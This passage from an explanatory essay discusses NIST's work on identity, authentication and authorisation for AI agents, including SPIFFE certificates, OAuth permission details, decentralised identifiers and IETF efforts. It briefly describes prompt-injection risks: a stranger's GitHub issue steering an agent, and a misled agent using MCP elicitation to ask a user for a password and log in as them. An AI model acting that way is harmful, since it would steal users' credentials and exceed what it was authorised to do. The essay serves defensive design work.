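- office agents that manage calendars, write policy documents and recommend decisions
- security agents that analyse a company's security data and recommend or take action
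- development agents that help to write and release software

Omar's coding agent would belong in the last group, but Ruth's travel agent, trip-agent-7, doesn't belong in any of them. To an airline, it is an agent from an untrusted outside source. NIST is leaving such agents for later because a company has more control over its own agents and the systems they use, and can see more of what they do.

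Much of the paper consists of questions. NIST asks what information an agent's identity must include, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, replace and revoke its keys. It asks how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what those will be. It also asks how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions, how to keep tamper-proof logs that link each action to that approval, and what can prevent prompt injection or limit the damage afterwards.

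One of NIST's authorisation questions concerns data that becomes sensitive only when combined. Suppose an office agent can read the directors' calendars and the company's travel bookings, and many employees can see one or the other. Together, the two sources show that two directors fly to the same competitor every week, which suggests a merger. Each request passes its own permission check, so the agent's answer would need a check too. NIST asks how to decide how sensitive such an answer is and whether the user may see it.

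NIST also wants to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that a policy can depend on the source. In the GitHub MCP demonstration, for example, once the agent had read an issue written by a stranger, software could have blocked it from opening private repositories. The tokens and mandates proposed for agents don't record whose text an agent has read.

These are the standards that NIST is considering for the project:

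| Standard | What it would do for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect them to tools and data, using the next two standards for permissions and login |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, with extensions | Issue tokens with limited permissions |
| OpenID Connect | Tell a service who the user is |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give each running program an identity |
| SCIM | Create, update and remove agents' identities across many systems |
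| Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) | Describe detailed permissions, which can change automatically when something happens |

SCIM could help with the problem of deleting a compromised agent everywhere it is registered, at least within one company.

### A certificate for a running program

Companies can already use workload identity to identify programs without giving them passwords. The system that runs a program confirms the program's identity. This avoids the need to store a password in a file, which must itself be protected, possibly with another password. SPIFFE is a set of rules for workload identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them.

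If the travel company used SPIRE, trip-agent-7 would get its identity like this:

1. An administrator registers a rule, such as "a program with this fingerprint, running under the 'booking' account on one of our servers, is the booking agent".
2. A SPIRE component on each server proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud provider.
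3. When trip-agent-7 starts, it asks the component on its server for an identity, without presenting any password.
4. The component asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with the rule.
5. If they match, the program receives a private key and a certificate signed by the central server.

The certificate might contain the following (simplified, with made-up values):

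```
name          spiffe://tripco.example/booking-agent
public key    7d20...
valid from    09:10
valid until   10:10
signed by     tripco.example
```

The program gets a new certificate before the old one expires, so nobody has to remember to replace it. A thief who copied the certificate and its key at 9:30 could use them for 40 minutes.

The certificate shows which program is connecting, but it contains nothing about Ruth or what she allowed. Every program that satisfies the rule gets the same name, so the airline couldn't use the name to tell the travel company's 2,000 agents apart. A loose rule would also weaken the check. If an administrator left out the program's fingerprint and relied on the account name, a malicious install script that the agent started could get the same certificate.

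The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes a stricter scheme that gives each agent its own short-lived identity, bound to signatures of its code and model. This would stop the travel company from replacing the model under the same identity, if whoever runs the model supplied the signatures.

### What NIST concluded from the comments

NIST's concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November conference talk. NIST drew on the responses for its August blog post, which mainly concludes that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. NIST thinks companies can do much of this now with SPIFFE and OAuth.

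Adopting OAuth doesn't by itself make permissions narrow, however. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which replaces a short word like "flights:book" with a structured description. Ruth's permission could then include her price limit (the values and most of the field names are made up):

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "actions": ["book"],
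  "destination": "LIS",
  "max_total": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "400.00" }
}]
```

Ruth can use the extension to specify the limit, but each airline must still decide what a "flight_booking" permission can contain and what to call its parts.

NIST also discusses agents that run on a person's computer and impersonate that person, with all their permissions. It expects this to continue because developers like working locally. It recommends running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off area that restricts what they can reach. Unlike a mandate, a sandbox can also restrict actions that need no credential.

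NIST compares agents that ask for approval too often to a known attack on logins, in which the attacker triggers one login prompt after another on the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. NIST also warns about "elicitation", an MCP feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then log in as the user. MCP's specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but the warning won't stop an agent that an attacker has misled.

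NIST mentions one remedy, a "flight plan" that the user approves before the agent starts, which reduces the number of approval prompts. It could also make prompt injection harder if the agent wrote the plan before reading any untrusted content and other software then enforced the plan. The agent would still have to ask the user whenever it met something unexpected, such as a cancelled flight.

NIST acknowledges that consumers are a harder case, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. It concludes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing their passwords. One reader commented on the post that people adopt these bad habits because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and that guidance won't change that. The objection is sound, although the reader was promoting a product. Correcting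 the MCP setup guides that GitGuardian partly blamed for exposed keys might do more good than another document on safe practice.

NIST has since published two related documents. In September, it finalised guidelines to help organisations keep tokens away from attackers (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. NIST had announced it in August as a set of lasting principles for agent identity. The example systems that would show whether the chosen standards work together are yet to come.

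### Company systems or open networks

Some commenters want NIST to look beyond companies from the start. astral100's *Re: Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) accepts that the focus on companies meets a real need, but asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers and the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. An agent on an open network like this may deal with thousands of people and programs with no common administrator.

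A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its holder can create without asking a company or government for it. Anyone who has the name can look up a short document with the holder's current public keys. If trip-agent-7 had an account on the AT Protocol, its document might look like this (simplified, with made-up values):

```
id              did:plc:k4tz...
also known as   trip-agent.example
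public key      zQ3s...
data stored at  https://host-one.example
```

The agent could change its key, its readable name or the company that stores its data and still keep the same "id". It would therefore have a lasting identifier, as in Drake's registry, but wouldn't need a security chip or a registrar's approval.

Anybody can create a thousand DIDs, so a DID offers no protection against Sybil attacks. It also doesn't show who is responsible for the agent. To show that, the travel company could issue a verifiable credential stating that trip-agent-7 works for it. The airline would check the signature, but would still have to decide whether to believe the travel company. DIDs also vary in how decentralised they are. Most AT Protocol accounts depend on one public directory for their documents, and another common kind of DID depends on a leased domain name.

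Organisations may find it harder to agree on whom to trust than on a common format. In a March reply to a separate NIST request about agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the governance of trust between organisations as weak. Its security specialists also warn that agents need fine-grained decisions from access systems that are still maturing. If so, a company may struggle to limit its agents even on its own network, which supports NIST's decision to start there.

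Hushmesh, a cryptographic identity company, raised a related objection in a comment on NIST's August post. An airline that accepts the travel company's agent also depends on the travel company's administrators, servers and handling of keys. If that agent passes the hotel search to another company's agent, the hotel depends on both companies. Each handoff adds dependencies, and Hushmesh argues that improving existing identity systems won't be enough because the hotel can't check most of these dependencies. Hushmesh wants each one linked to a cryptographic identifier. That could show the hotel which companies it depends on, but the hotel would still have to judge whether they were careful.

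The two positions are closer than they may seem, because company agents already use outside services. Omar's agent may belong to a company, but it publishes to a package registry that the company doesn't run. SpruceID, which builds verifiable credential systems and also sent comments to NIST, likewise describes agents that organisations use to maintain code and run business processes. It could sell its credentials to companies as well as to the public.

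Starting with companies seems right for a laboratory that has to build something, since one administrator can register every agent and change every rule. But NIST would learn little from a successful demonstration there about how an airline should treat a stranger's agent. It could learn more, without covering the whole open internet, by including a separately managed package registry in the software development example.

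### OAuth, WIMSE and AUDIT at the IETF

At the IETF, the OAuth group works on how a person or organisation grants permissions to software. A newer group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on how running programs prove their identities to one another across different systems. An agent needs both, and an Internet-Draft from March 2026 combines them. For trip-agent-7, the combination could work roughly like this:

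1. The travel company's own system gives the agent a short-lived workload credential, as SPIRE does.
2. The agent uses it to authenticate to the airline's authorisation server, so it doesn't need a stored password.
3. Ruth approves the booking, and the server issues an OAuth token that names her and the agent.
4. The agent presents the token to the airline and proves that it holds the matching key.

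The airline's server has to recognise credentials from the travel company, so the two companies must first agree to trust each other's systems. A common message format makes that agreement easier to carry out but doesn't replace it.

NIST mentions two other emerging standards. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant lets an employer's login system confirm an employee's identity to an outside service, so the employee doesn't have to approve each connection separately. Transaction Tokens carry the details of a permission through a series of programs and are meant to give each program only the authority it needs. Token exchange leaves that limit to each server's policy.

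The identity consultant Heather Flanagan attended the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where the two groups held a joint session. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that people there discussed an ambiguity in OAuth's client identifiers, which may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If all 2,000 of the travel company's agents share one client identifier and an attacker misleads one of them, the airline can block either all of them or none. If each copy had its own identifier, the airline could block only the misled one. But the identifier of a copy that works only for Ruth could then be used to track her, even if it didn't include her name.

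The meeting also included a "birds of a feather" session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). People at the IETF use these sessions to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a working group. Such a group could work on how to trace an action through several companies' agents. When Ruth's hotel booking goes wrong, for example, the hotel, the hotel agent's company and the travel company may each have a log that covers one step, with no shared number to connect the logs.

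### Why identify an agent at all

Flanagan came away from the meeting asking why anyone wants to identify agents. She gives four reasons, and for Ruth's agent they call for quite different information:

| Reason | What the airline needs to know | Does it need Ruth's name? |
|---|---|---|
| To settle who pays for a mistake | Who is responsible and what Ruth authorised | Perhaps, if there is a dispute |
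| To serve the agent more efficiently | That the visitor is software | No |
| To keep out attackers and manage traffic | Whether the agent has permission, and how to block it | Usually not |
| To protect income from adverts and upgrades | That no person will see them | No |

An airline must know a passenger's name to issue a ticket, but not to let an agent compare fares. Flanagan notes that a service can also confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission. Similarly, a concert venue can check a ticket without learning who bought it.

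Her main worry is what services could learn about people by combining records of their agents' work. Websites already track visitors, but an agent's instructions can also reveal what a person wants and why. In one of her examples, somebody asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, but neither it nor a hotel or payment company needs to know about the interview. If they all receive the same identifier for the agent and a description of its task, somebody could combine their records and learn all of these details.

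However, two industry coalitions argued to NIST that a person who loses money needs to find out who caused the loss, Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They want lasting logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. Without such logs, they expect trust in shopping by agents to erode, particularly for expensive purchases. Flanagan herself considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent.

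But accountability doesn't require every service to know who Ruth is. The travel company could give her agent a different identifier at each service, sign a statement that it will answer for the agent's actions, and keep the link to Ruth in its own records. The airline would know whom to sue, and could ask for Ruth's name if it had a legal reason to. The arrangement would make the travel company a tempting target for thieves and governments, since it alone would hold those records. It also works only if the company keeps honest records and is still in business when a dispute begins.

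Intentions are harder to protect. NIST asks how agents can log their intent as well as their actions, because a record of what Ruth asked for would show whether the agent had disobeyed her. Her request is also the information Flanagan most wants to keep from spreading. As a partial solution, the agent could give the airline only a hash of Ruth's instructions, mixed with a random number so that nobody could guess them. If she later complained that the agent had booked the wrong week, she could reveal the instructions and the number, and the airline could check that they matched the hash. If those instructions mentioned the job interview, she would have to reveal that too, unless the agent had hashed each instruction separately.
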